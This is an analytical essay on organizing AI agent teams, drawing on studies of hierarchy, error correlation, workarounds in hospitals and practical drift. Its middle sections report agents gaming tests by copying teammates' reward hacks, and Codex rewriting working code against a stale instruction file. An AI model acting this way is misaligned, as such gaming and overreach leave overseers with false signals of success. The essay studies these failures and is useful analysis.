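| Correlation (r) | First agent's misses that the second catches | Recalled products that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% |

A second copy is most useful for catching random slips, such as a step the first copy forgot late in a long session. The reviewing agents in the Bun port didn't see the reasoning behind each change, which also gave them some protection against being talked into a bad idea. But if training has left the model with a mistaken view of what counts as a recalled product, every copy has the same view, even with a fresh context window.

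Anthropic had a version of this problem when choosing training examples. Kutasov and colleagues first gave a model explicit instructions to remove examples in which the AI misbehaved. They also tried a preference model, which scores answers by how good they seem, and got worse results. They attribute this to the preference model's poor sense of proper behavior in such scenarios, and note that the model was similar to Claude.

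A model from a different developer should make a better checker, though perhaps by less than one would hope. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

Doctors share mistakes too, because they read the same textbooks. But they differ in experience and habits, as the Michigan surgeons did in skill. That variation is bad for patients who get a weaker surgeon, but it also makes a second opinion worth having. A company that runs copies of one model gets more uniform work, but the copies are less likely to catch each other's mistakes.

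### Liability and retraining

A doctor who harms a patient through carelessness can lose money, reputation and her license, which gives her a reason to check her own work. A model has none of these to lose, so liability can work only through the people and companies behind it. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages after the chatbot on its website misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travelers. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed. Such rulings give companies a reason to check their agents.

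Doctors are also supposed to keep learning, while a model's dispositions stay fixed until its developer trains it again. The correction can then reach every copy at once, faster than any profession can update its members. The same update can also spread a new fault to every copy, and newer models aren't always more compliant. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored two points lower than GPT-5 Thinking on OpenAI's test, although with 596 conversations a gap that small could easily be chance.

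### Judgment without a record

The case for relying on dispositions is that every other standard covers only what somebody thought of in advance. An agent that cares whether customers get hurt, or at least reliably acts as if it does, might look into the heater's safety even if no rule required it. Anthropic's experiments offer some evidence that training can carry over to new situations, since training a model on advice about other people's dilemmas improved how it acted when it faced its own.

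The objection is that nobody can see a model's dispositions by looking at it. Nobody can see a doctor's character that way either, but her diploma certifies that qualified people watched her work for years, and she then builds a record of patients, complaints and colleagues' opinions. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, explains why outsiders struggle to collect similar evidence about models. Some violations are hard to notice, such as manipulation the user doesn't recognize, and developers in a hurry may test badly. Kutasov and colleagues admit that Anthropic's audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

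OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning. It concedes that this documentation will be hard to make as rigorous as that for aviation or nuclear power, because each gain in capability adds new complexity.

A company could try to build a record itself. By a standard rule of thumb, if something has not happened in n independent trials, the company can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. To show that an agent commits some serious fault in fewer than one refund in 10,000, the company would have to check 30,000 refunds and find no such fault. At 200 a day, this would take 150 working days of the close supervision it hoped to avoid, and the developer might well replace the model before then. The developer could collect the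 same evidence much faster, because each copy's behavior is evidence about all the others. But customers would then have to trust the developer, which sells the model, to report what it found.

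## Mutual adjustment and hierarchy in teams of AI agents

Agents can divide a job among themselves as well as check one another's answers. When they divide a job, they can coordinate by adjusting to one another, taking orders from a lead agent or following a fixed procedure. Researchers have tried all three, but most of their experiments change several things at once.

MetaGPT, a system from 2023, copied the procedures of a software company. Each agent's prompt gave it a job. A product manager wrote the requirements, an architect turned them into a design, a project manager split the design into tasks, engineers wrote the code and a tester checked it. The agents passed each other documents in a set format instead of chatting, so in Mintzberg's terms MetaGPT relied on standardized processes and outputs. ChatDev, another early system, also gave its agents fixed jobs in a software pipeline.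 When such a system did well, nobody could tell whether the company structure had helped, because each system combined it with particular prompts and tools.

### Layers like a company's

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares a hierarchy with a flat team. In the hierarchy, three agents, called the chief executive officer, chief technology officer and chief operating officer, plan the work and decide how many others to involve. A drafter then answers the question, sometimes with help from a reviewer and a specialist. A final layer puts the answer into the required form and checks the format. In the flat team, the same agents discuss the question as equals for up to three rounds, and only the format check stays separate.

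The table shows scores out of 100 on three tests. MuSiQue requires combining facts from several texts, MuSR requires reasoning about long stories, and SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that can't be answered from the text.

| Test | Model | One agent | Flat team | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51 | 50 | 69 |
| MuSiQue | GPT-OSS-120B | 38 | 48 | 58 |
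| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 15 | 33 |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29 | 62 | 65 |
| MuSR | GPT-OSS-120B | 51 | 69 | 60 |
| MuSR | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 37 | 34 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31 | 29 | 63 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | 27 | 31 | 63 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 28 | 45 |

The hierarchy beat the flat team in seven of nine comparisons and used 46 to 79 percent fewer tokens in all nine. Wang and colleagues do not report how many questions they used.

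Some of the gain may have little to do with rank. Scores on MuSiQue and SQuAD 2.0 depend on how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer loses marks. A single GPT-5 mini scored only 31 on SQuAD 2.0, which suggests that the form of its answers was part of the problem. The hierarchy gave one agent the final say over that form, which is as much an output standard as a chain of command. The hierarchy also declined to answer 19 to 37 percent of the SQuAD questions that had no answer, while the flat team declined at most 3 percent. Part of the saving in tokens came from using fewer agents, because the managers could hand an easy question to the drafter alone.

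### A fixed order with free roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, based on more than 20,000 runs with eight models. Its main comparison covered four arrangements. In a pilot, eight agents running GPT-4.1 mini worked on complex business tasks, and another model graded the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

| Arrangement | How the agents coordinate | Quality |
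|---|---|---|
| Sequential | They work in a fixed order. Each reads all the finished work so far, then picks its own role or sits out | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles, and the others work in parallel | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | All announce the role they intend to take, then all decide at once | 0.510 |
| Shared | All see which roles agents took on past tasks, then all decide at once | 0.503 |

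In a larger test with 16 agents and 120 tasks per model, the sequential arrangement scored 14 percent higher than the coordinator with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 percent higher with each of two other models. With Claude, the scores were about 14 and 12.3 marks out of 16.

Despite the title, the winning team had considerable structure. Its fixed order is a process standard, and within it the agents adjusted to the work that earlier agents had finished. The agents with the most freedom did worst because they couldn't see one another's choices and therefore often duplicated roles. The comparison with the coordinator also doesn't separate the effect of authority from the effect of information. The coordinator's agents worked in parallel and couldn't read one another's results. They might have done as well as the sequential team if the coordinator had passed them finished work.

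Dochkina also found that letting agents choose their roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score slightly, from 0.574 to 0.594, but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. She concludes that weaker models need fixed roles. But GLM-5 was one of the models that gained 12 percent from the sequential arrangement, in which agents also choose their own roles. It may have coped with the choice as long as it could see what the others had done. The tasks were synthetic and no person graded the work, so the ranking might change in a real company. Teams of 256 agents did no better than teams of 64 and cost 4.6 times as much.

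### The power to send work back

A cleaner experiment, *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), varied only whether the manager could send work back. Teams of five agents (a manager, a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a critic) wrote market reports on 43 gaming laptops from product specifications and customer reviews. In one version the manager could send work back up to twice per report, and in the other it could only comment. Each laptop got one report from each version, with the same model in each role, for a total of 86 reports.

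Five models rated the reports from 1 to 5. They scored the flat team's reports as more useful (4.72 versus 4.62, p = 0.009) and slightly clearer (p = 0.030). The teams whose manager could reject work used 51.5 percent more tokens.

The difference between the two versions arose after the first drafts, which were statistically indistinguishable. When the manager sent a draft back, the writer typically kept 88 percent of it and made the rest more cautious, adding about two hedging words such as "may" or "could" per 1,000 words. The agents mostly softened the argument, where a human writer might have rethought it. In the 11 runs where the manager never used its power, the reports were no worse than the flat team's.

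The loss of quality is less certain than the change in wording. A tenth of a point is small, and the judges may mark down hedges even when the evidence is weak enough to justify them. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written which. They preferred the flat team's report in 21 of the 39 choices that were not ties, about what chance would produce.

The flat team also kept a fixed order of work, so the experiment compares a standard procedure with the same procedure plus a supervisor and offers little evidence about agents that organize themselves. Agachan and colleagues recommend that a manager send work back only when it has found something checkable, such as a missing section. That would help explain why the hierarchy did well in the OrgAgent tests, where a reviewer could compare a short answer with the text. But the laptop experiment could not test the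 recommendation, because the manager could easily check only the specifications, and 85 of the 86 reports had them all right.

### Mintzberg's mechanisms as a setting

*Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes IMACS, a system that lets the user choose which of Mintzberg's five coordination mechanisms a team of agents uses. The user separately chooses the members' roles, which member is accountable for the result, and a protocol, which is the procedure for combining the members' work into one answer, such as a vote or a debate. In principle, a researcher could therefore change only the mechanism and observe the effect.

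Chen and colleagues instead compared three ready-made teams that differed in several respects at once. On a test of school mathematics, the teams got 5, 6 and 7 questions out of 10 right by voting, and 7, 8 and 9 right by debate. Differences of one or two questions are probably noise. When Chen and colleagues ran three versions of one team that differed only in a label that plays no part in voting or debate, the scores in a single run still varied by an average of 1.7 questions out of 10.

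Their controlled experiment varied which agent was accountable and kept the coordinating mechanism the same. Moving accountability from one agent to the other made a consistent difference only under a protocol in which the accountable agent writes the final answer. The two agents ran on different models, so under that protocol the move simply changed which model wrote that answer.

The mechanism setting might have had little effect even if they had varied it. In IMACS, the setting changes which mechanism the agents' prompts name, but not the protocol the agents follow. The prompt for a team set to direct supervision would say that it had a supervisor, but that supervisor could reject work only if the protocol allowed it. A proper test would have to change who can see, assign and refuse work, as Agachan and colleagues did with the power to refuse. It would also need more than ten questions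 per result. Reliably detecting a rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 percent would take roughly 300 questions for each mechanism, or somewhat fewer if every team answered the same ones.

None of the protocols clearly beat the best single model. The best protocol scored 0.54 to the single model's 0.53 on one test, and the two tied on the other four. The best single model varied by test, though, so a company would have to find out which one to use.

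### How agent teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 recorded runs of popular systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, into 14 types. About 32 percent of the failures were what they call inter-agent misalignment, such as one agent ignoring what another had told it. The rest involved how the system was designed or how its results were checked.

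That 32 percent probably overstates the role of coordination, because 13.2 points of it come from agents whose actions did not match their own reasoning, a mistake an agent working alone can also make. Without those cases, the share falls to about 19 percent.

However, some failures of checking are also failures of coordination. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which later agents turned weak evidence into a confident forecast because none of them checked what earlier agents had passed on. In another case, agents criticized one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. Cemri and colleagues would count the pipeline's error as poor checking, but it happened at a handover between agents. The models they studied are also old, so the proportions may have changed.

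### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents that adapt to one another can also copy one another's bad behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to fit the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's earlier code, labeled by whether it had passed the tests. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheating code had passed, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

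To check that the record was the cause, Vaid planted cheats in it. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments. Luna's rate was high even without a planted cheat, apparently because the team's instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave the same sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. A company could encourage cheating just by telling its agents how it accepts work.

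Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the record, which still showed code that passed the test, also cheated. Warnings worked better when the cheat was not labeled as accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat with no label, while 82 percent copied one labeled as accepted.

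Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheat in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The danger also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a company should not assume that one developer's models are always safer. A team that coordinates through a shared record needs members trained to keep to the rules when a colleague doesn't. Vaid also suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

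### Human limits and agents' own limits

Cemri and colleagues argue that designing agent teams requires an understanding of organizations, because capable members can still form a badly organized team. Xian and colleagues go further and argue that developers should build organizational principles into agent systems. They count a principle as useful if the system performs better with it than without it, which at least makes the claim testable. They suggest, for example, that debate among agents works like conflict in a human group, where some disagreement improves decisions but too much makes them worse.

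Dochkina objects in particular to fixed roles, arguing that assigning roles in advance "replicates human limitations onto entities that lack them". A person takes years to become an architect or an analyst, so an organization has good reason to keep people in the jobs they trained for, but a model can switch between these roles immediately.

The results from the sequential teams support Dochkina's view of roles, but those teams also needed a fixed order. The laptop reports give another reason not to copy human organizations too closely, since the agents hedged in response to a manager's authority. The OrgAgent results support borrowing from companies, though they don't show which part of the hierarchy helped. IMACS gives little evidence either way.

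In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent working alone has the whole history of the task in its context, while a team has to compress that history into messages and loses some of it. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with the same tools and computing budget. Relative to the single agent, teams did best on financial analysis that they could split into parts, scoring up to 81 percent higher. They did worst on planning tasks in which each step depended on earlier ones, where every kind of team scored lower than the single agent, by up to 70 percent.

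This is close to Thompson's advice to put the most interdependent jobs in the same small group. For agents, the smallest group is a single context window. Kim and colleagues also found that errors spread less when a central agent checked the others' work. They grew by a factor of about 4 in teams with such a check and about 17 in teams whose members worked independently. People divide work partly because nobody can learn every job, and agents don't have that problem. But agents lose information at handovers and pass on errors, so the parts of organization theory that deal with those problems seem more likely to carry over than job titles are.

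Some tasks need only one capable agent, so the choice of team structure doesn't matter. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. The OrgAgent results appear to contradict this, since the hierarchy beat a single agent in all nine comparisons. But the hierarchy also used between 4 and 22 times as many tokens, and a single agent given that many might have done as well. The 45 percent threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in performance. Still, as models improve, a single agent will exceed the threshold on more tasks.

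Other jobs involve more text than fits in one context window, or must be done faster than one agent could do them. The port of Bun was one such job, though Sumner had to stop the agents from undoing one another's work.

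## Work-to-rule, workarounds and the gaps in written procedures

Sumner's agents began undoing one another's work, which their instructions did not forbid because nobody had foreseen the problem. Procedures for people have gaps too, but experienced staff often fill them without telling anyone, so managers may not know where the gaps are. A work-to-rule, a form of industrial action in which staff do exactly what the written rules require and no more, can expose these gaps. So can a workaround, in which somebody departs from procedure to get the work done despite an obstacle.

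### When everybody obeys the rules

In *Two Cheers for Anarchism* (excerpted on the economics blog EconLog), the political scientist James Scott gives two examples of work-to-rule. When Paris taxi drivers had a grievance against the city, they would all suddenly begin to obey every traffic regulation, and traffic would stop. Scott thinks traffic normally kept moving only because drivers practiced a "judicious disregard of many regulations". At the construction machinery maker Caterpillar, workers in a long dispute gave up the quicker methods they had devised on the job and went back to the engineers' procedures, knowing that this would slow the work and lower its quality.

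Scott concludes that rules can never fully explain how work gets done. If the rules contained everything the work needed, people who followed them exactly would get the usual results. They don't get those results, so the rules must omit something or get something wrong. But this inference holds only if nothing else changed when people began to follow the rules, and if the usual results were acceptable.

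Caterpillar's workers returned from a strike in 1992 without a contract, worked to rule, and struck again from 1994 to 1995. In a 2008 article, the economist Alexandre Mas compared resale prices and found that machines built at plants in dispute sold for about 5 percent less. He put the loss from their poorer quality at $400 million or more. Quality may have fallen because the engineers' procedures were worse than the workers' own. But angry workers may also have taken less care, and during the second strike the company kept production going with office staff and replacements, so resale prices cannot separate these causes.

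The usual pace of work may also have been too risky. In the summer of 1968, American air traffic controllers slowed traffic by strictly keeping aircraft as far apart as regulations required. On July 19, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's chronology, nearly 2,000 aircraft around New York took off or landed late, some by as much as three hours. Heavy summer traffic caused part of the delay. Controllers had been trimming the safety margin set by the regulations to keep up with demand. The regulations did not omit anything that controllers needed to know.

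Other rules exist mainly to settle who is at fault. Suppose the refund office requires clerks to check every returned item for all possible defects. Nobody expects a clerk to take a kettle apart, but if she puts a faulty kettle back on the shelf, the office can point out that she broke the rule. If the clerks obeyed the rule, the line of customers would stop moving within the hour.

| Why exact obedience slows the work | Example | What would help |
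|---|---|---|
| The rule omits or misstates how to do the job | Caterpillar's engineering procedures, if the workers' methods were better | Rewrite the rule with the workers |
| The rule trades time for safety | Distances between aircraft | Hire more controllers or schedule fewer flights |
| The rule exists to assign blame | Checking for all possible defects | Require only the checks that somebody expects |
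| Staff withhold effort | Careless assembly during a dispute | Settle the dispute |

Scott's conclusion fits the first row best. A manager could rule out resentment, the explanation in the last row, if an experienced and willing worker also slows down when asked to follow the manual exactly.

People can also fill a gap without breaking any rule. EconLog cites Rida Qadri's account of delivery drivers in Indonesia, who correct for faulty GPS locations and remember which roads have potholes and which traffic lights stay red longest. The app assigns the orders, but it depends on this knowledge.

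### Barcodes in hospitals

Workarounds happen on ordinary days, so researchers can study them without waiting for a dispute. Many have studied nurses who use barcode systems to give out medicines. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package, and the computer checks that the patient, medicine, dose, route and time are right. *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, the plan for a study at several hospitals, quotes a definition of workarounds as informal, temporary ways of "handling exceptions to normal workflow".

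Ross Koppel and colleagues (2008) examined barcode systems at five American hospitals by shadowing nurses, interviewing staff and analyzing the systems' records. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to computer carts so they could scan them without going to the bedside. Others carried several patients' pre-scanned medicines on one cart. The causes included torn labels, soaked or missing wristbands, failing batteries, weak wireless signals and emergencies. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2 percent of patients and 10.3 percent of medications charted.

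These override rates do not measure how often nurses used workarounds. A nurse who overrides an alert because a label is torn is using an option the designers provided. If she scans a copy of the patient's wristband kept on her cart, which is a workaround, there may be no alert to override.

*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* draws on observations of nurses at four Dutch hospitals from 2014 to 2016. The observers did not reveal what they were looking for. Nurses used at least one workaround in 63 percent of 5,793 medication administrations, and the odds of a workaround were more than five times as high when there were six or more patients per nurse as when there were fewer. In a related 2018 analysis, Willem van der Veen and colleagues found that the odds of a medication error were about three times as high when the nurse had used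 a workaround.

This counts against the idea that nurses depart from procedure only when they can do so safely, but it does not prove that the workarounds caused the errors. Most errors were missed doses, and a nurse with too many patients may both skip scans and miss doses.

Hospitals can remove many of the causes themselves. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, lists poor maintenance, inflexible software and a shortage of readable barcodes among the obstacles that nurses face.

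### Repair or loss of protection

To tell whether a workaround is harmful, one has to know what the skipped step was for. The wristband scan is meant to confirm that the person in the bed is the person named on the prescription. If the band is too wet to scan, and the nurse asks the patient for his name and date of birth and compares them with the chart, she has made the same check another way. If she scans the copy on her cart, she has confirmed that the medicine matches the copy but hasn't checked who the patient is.

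She may also have created a false record. An override lets a manager see that something went wrong and ask why, but a scan from the cart is recorded as a proper bedside check, so the hospital has no reason to replace the wristband or look for the error.

A nurse learns little from her own experience about whether she can safely skip the scan that confirms a patient's identity. Nearly every patient is the right one, so she could skip it for months without harming anybody. She can judge how long the scan takes much more easily than how often it prevents serious harm, which is one reason practice can drift from procedure.

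Even a good workaround usually fixes only the immediate problem. Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for a 2003 article and found that the nurses tried to address the underlying cause of a problem in only about 7 percent of cases. A nurse who was missing supplies, for example, would usually find them and go back to her patients. This was reasonable on a busy shift, but it left the next nurse with the same shortage. Some workarounds also keep problems out of the records. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a 2013 review, mentions a study of nurses who avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error.

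Nurses do not necessarily take workarounds lightly. *I know I shouldn't but …* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2025) describes an "inevitable tension" for nurses who use workarounds to be good nurses.

### Enabling and coercive rules

Paul Adler and Bryan Borys argued in 1996 that people's reaction to formal procedures depends on what kind they are as well as how many there are. An enabling procedure helps competent people do their work and deal with surprises. A coercive one is meant to force compliance from people its designers do not trust. Adler and Borys took the idea from equipment design, where engineers can either help users handle breakdowns or try to keep users away from the machinery. They named four features that distinguish the two kinds of procedure. The barcode examples in the table are invented.

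| Feature | Enabling version | Coercive version |
|---|---|---|
| Repair: users can fix breakdowns and improve the procedure | A nurse reports a bad label from the scanner, and the pharmacy changes the packaging | Managers treat every departure as a violation |
| Internal transparency: users can see how the procedure works and why | The screen explains why the computer rejected the medicine | The screen shows an error code |
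| Global transparency: users can see how their part fits into the whole | The nurse can see that a doctor changed the order an hour ago | The nurse sees only her own list of tasks |
| Flexibility: users can adapt the procedure to the case | In an emergency, she gives the medicine first and records it afterward with a reason | The computer insists on one order of steps |

The article is mostly theory, so its four features are better treated as a design checklist than as a proven remedy. The features also help mainly with coordination problems. If a nurse is stealing painkillers, the hospital has a control problem and will not want her to adapt the procedure. A better explanation of the rule on distances between aircraft would also not have given the controllers of 1968 more time.

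The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe defended formal rules more broadly in *When Formality Works* (2001). He argued that they are simplified descriptions of the work, and that they can succeed if they capture enough of what matters, if people can understand and communicate them, and if somebody keeps correcting them. A good blueprint shows a carpenter where a wall goes but leaves out most of the job, including how to hold a hammer, because carpenters already know the rest. By this standard, a gap in a procedure is a fault only if nobody has the skill to fill it.

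du Gay and Lopdrup-Hjorth (2016), in *Fear of the Formal*, take this defense further. They trace many current problems in organizations to the belief that "formality is a fraud", which reformers have acted on by dismantling rules and hierarchies. They draw on Chester Barnard, an executive who wrote about organizations in the 1930s. Barnard saw value in informal groups, but thought that one could not know in advance what they would do.

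This is a good reply to the stronger readings of Scott. His examples show what happens when people keep the rules and withdraw their informal help, but nobody in them tried informal help without rules. The Paris taxi drivers who ignored many regulations still relied on everyone else to drive on the right. Scott himself does not call for an end to formal authority, and he writes in the same book that abolishing the state "is not an option".

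### Agents that follow the text

An AI agent that finds a gap in its instructions can follow them literally, improvise, or stop and ask. Like the willing worker who tests the manual, it has no grievance, so withheld effort cannot explain poor results when it works to rule.

Xu and Wu (2026) ran a similar test in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might ask for progress messages with a print command, while the code used a logging system. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project, which required four or five choices between the two conventions. In half the runs, an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file told the agent to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation,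 and to report each inconsistency.

| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex | Codex with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Without the sentence, Claude Code noticed nearly every conflict but usually followed the file anyway. In one final reply, it listed the existing modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the working code were at fault. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In 20 runs, a quarter of its total, it changed working code so that it followed the file. After 17 of these rewrites, the code no longer passed the tests that came with the project.

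Noticing an exception and acting on it are therefore separate abilities, at least for Claude Code. Xu and Wu think the agents deferred to the file because the harness presents it as instructions, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that hostile text hidden in a web page cannot take control of the agent. The same training makes an agent follow an outdated rule in the file even when the code contradicts it.

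The extra sentence works well, but it gives the agent a different rule without helping it tell which source is right. In every project, Xu and Wu treated the file as the outdated source. Suppose a team has just changed its file to move from print commands to logging. An agent with the extra sentence would keep writing print commands because the old code is full of them. But it would also report the conflict, so the team could correct either the rule or the code. This is close to what Adler and Borys meant by repair.

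### Agents that guess or ask

The agents in that experiment ran unattended, so they had nobody to ask. When people are available, an agent has to notice that something is missing, decide whether it matters, and ask a question that somebody can answer.

The models of 2025, which are now old, were poor at recognizing what their instructions left out and asking for it. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from software tasks and found that agents struggled to distinguish incomplete instructions from complete ones. When the agents did ask a simulated user, they performed up to 74 percent better than when they worked without answers. In QuestBench, a test by Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang, each problem lacked one necessary fact, and the model had to choose the question that would supply it. The best models did well on simple mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 percent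 of the time on logic and planning problems.

More recent work suggests that the difficulty remains. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks with missing information, concludes that they lack reliable ways to recognize what is missing and to ask only when the answer is worth the interruption. It also notes that an agent can sometimes find a missing detail itself, for instance by listing the files in a folder. A guess based on such a search may be good, but agents have also taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone intended.

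The value of a question depends on what a wrong guess would cost. Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L the time needed to put a wrong guess right, a the chance that the person can answer, and c the time the question takes. The agent should ask when

a·p·L > c

In the refund office, each referral takes the supervisor 20 minutes. If she can always answer, the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong is above about 2 percent for a mistake that would take up 900 minutes, as with the recalled heater, and above 22 percent for one that would take up only 90. If she knows the answer only half the time, both thresholds double. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies both which missing details affect success on 700 software tasks and whether users can supply them.

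Telling an agent to ask when in doubt does not solve this. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models prompted this way either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. In the refund office, an agent that asked about all 200 daily requests would need 4,000 minutes of the supervisor's time a day, ten times what she has.

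They instead trained a model to ask better questions. During training, a second model estimates how likely the correct answer is before and after the user replies, and the question earns credit for the difference between the logarithms:

credit = ln p(correct answer, given the reply) − ln p(correct answer, without it)

The credit is ln 4, or about 1.4, if the reply raises the probability from 20 to 80 percent, and zero if a vague question leaves it at 20 percent. A separate reward teaches the model when to ask and when to answer directly. The trained model beat the strongest competing method on three question-answering tests, even though that method used a larger model.

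This training requires examples for which somebody already knows the correct answer and whether the query was ambiguous. An office could label the cases its clerks referred, but not the exceptions that nobody noticed, which it most needs the agent to learn.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has chosen something close to work-to-rule for its MAI models. In September 2026, it published a draft code of conduct that ranks above the policies of the companies that deploy the models, which rank above users' preferences. Hennis (2026) reports in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that the draft requires a model to fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. The model also must not hide records of its actions from human auditors. Woollacott (2026) notes in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company is not yet training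 models on the draft. It plans to publish a revised version toward the end of the year to guide development from 2027.

The argument for this choice is similar to the argument against scanning wristbands from a cart. When a model fails openly, somebody learns that a rule conflicts with the task, but a quiet workaround lets the task succeed and hides the conflict, even if the rule was there to protect people.

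This leaves the company that deploys the model with unfinished work. Hennis advises the company to warn its service desk that the model may be working as designed when it refuses to finish a job. If an agent in the refund office stopped on 2 percent of requests, the supervisor would have four more cases a day, or 80 minutes of work. She would also have to clean up any job the agent abandoned halfway, such as a refund it had paid but not recorded. Because the code takes precedence over the company's policies, she could not fix a badly drafted clause by adding her own exception.

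The draft also gives file contents no authority by default, which protects models from hostile text. If Xu and Wu are right about why agents follow outdated files, a model trained this way might also follow them unless it was instructed to trust the code.

The harm from failing a task depends heavily on what happens while the work is delayed. A customer can usually wait a day for a refund, so the agent may as well stop. But if a nurse's scanner fails during a cardiac arrest, she has to act immediately, and a hospital that wanted her to follow the barcode procedure exactly would need a procedure that already covered the emergency. The draft's word "meaningfully" leaves some room for such cases, but the model then has to judge which violations are meaningful, and Microsoft has to find out whether it judges them well.

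## How practice drifts away from procedure

A workaround that keeps succeeding can become the normal way of doing a job, and newcomers then learn it instead of the written procedure. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer, called this "practical drift" and defined it as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He used the idea to explain an accident on April 14, 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard.

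### The shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect the Kurds there. Air Force fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, Army Black Hawk helicopters carried people and supplies, and controllers aboard a radar plane were supposed to track both. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the US Congress's audit office, quotes a general who counted more than 50,000 flight hours without a major mishap before the accident.

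That morning, the helicopters left a base just inside the zone for a town much deeper in it. Two F-15 fighters entered the zone about 25 minutes later and detected something flying low and slowly. Their identification equipment received no lasting friendly response. Each pilot flew past once, probably too fast and too far away to see any markings, and the lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones. The helicopter crews had told the radar plane where they were going, but no controller warned the fighters.

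Standing orders required every aircraft in the zone to use the same radio frequency. The fighters did, but the helicopters stayed on the one assigned for the flight there. Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, reports that crews had gradually stopped observing this rule and that nobody on the radar plane told the helicopters to switch. But according to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, the operation's commander testified that staff had presented the helicopters' frequency to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' new anti-jamming radios. Fighter pilots could turn the anti-jamming mode off and had orders to do so when talking to several types of aircraft. That list left out Black Hawk helicopters, so the two groups could not have talked to each other even on the right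 frequency.

The daily flight orders should also have warned the fighter pilots about the helicopters. They gave exact times for other aircraft but only "as required" for the helicopters, because the Army's plans changed from day to day. That line told the F-15 pilots nothing useful, and the sheet they carried on their knees left it out. The head of an F-16 squadron, whose pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters, had made a special effort to get the Army's schedule. The operation's commander flew with that squadron, saw the schedule at its briefings and assumed that every squadron had it.

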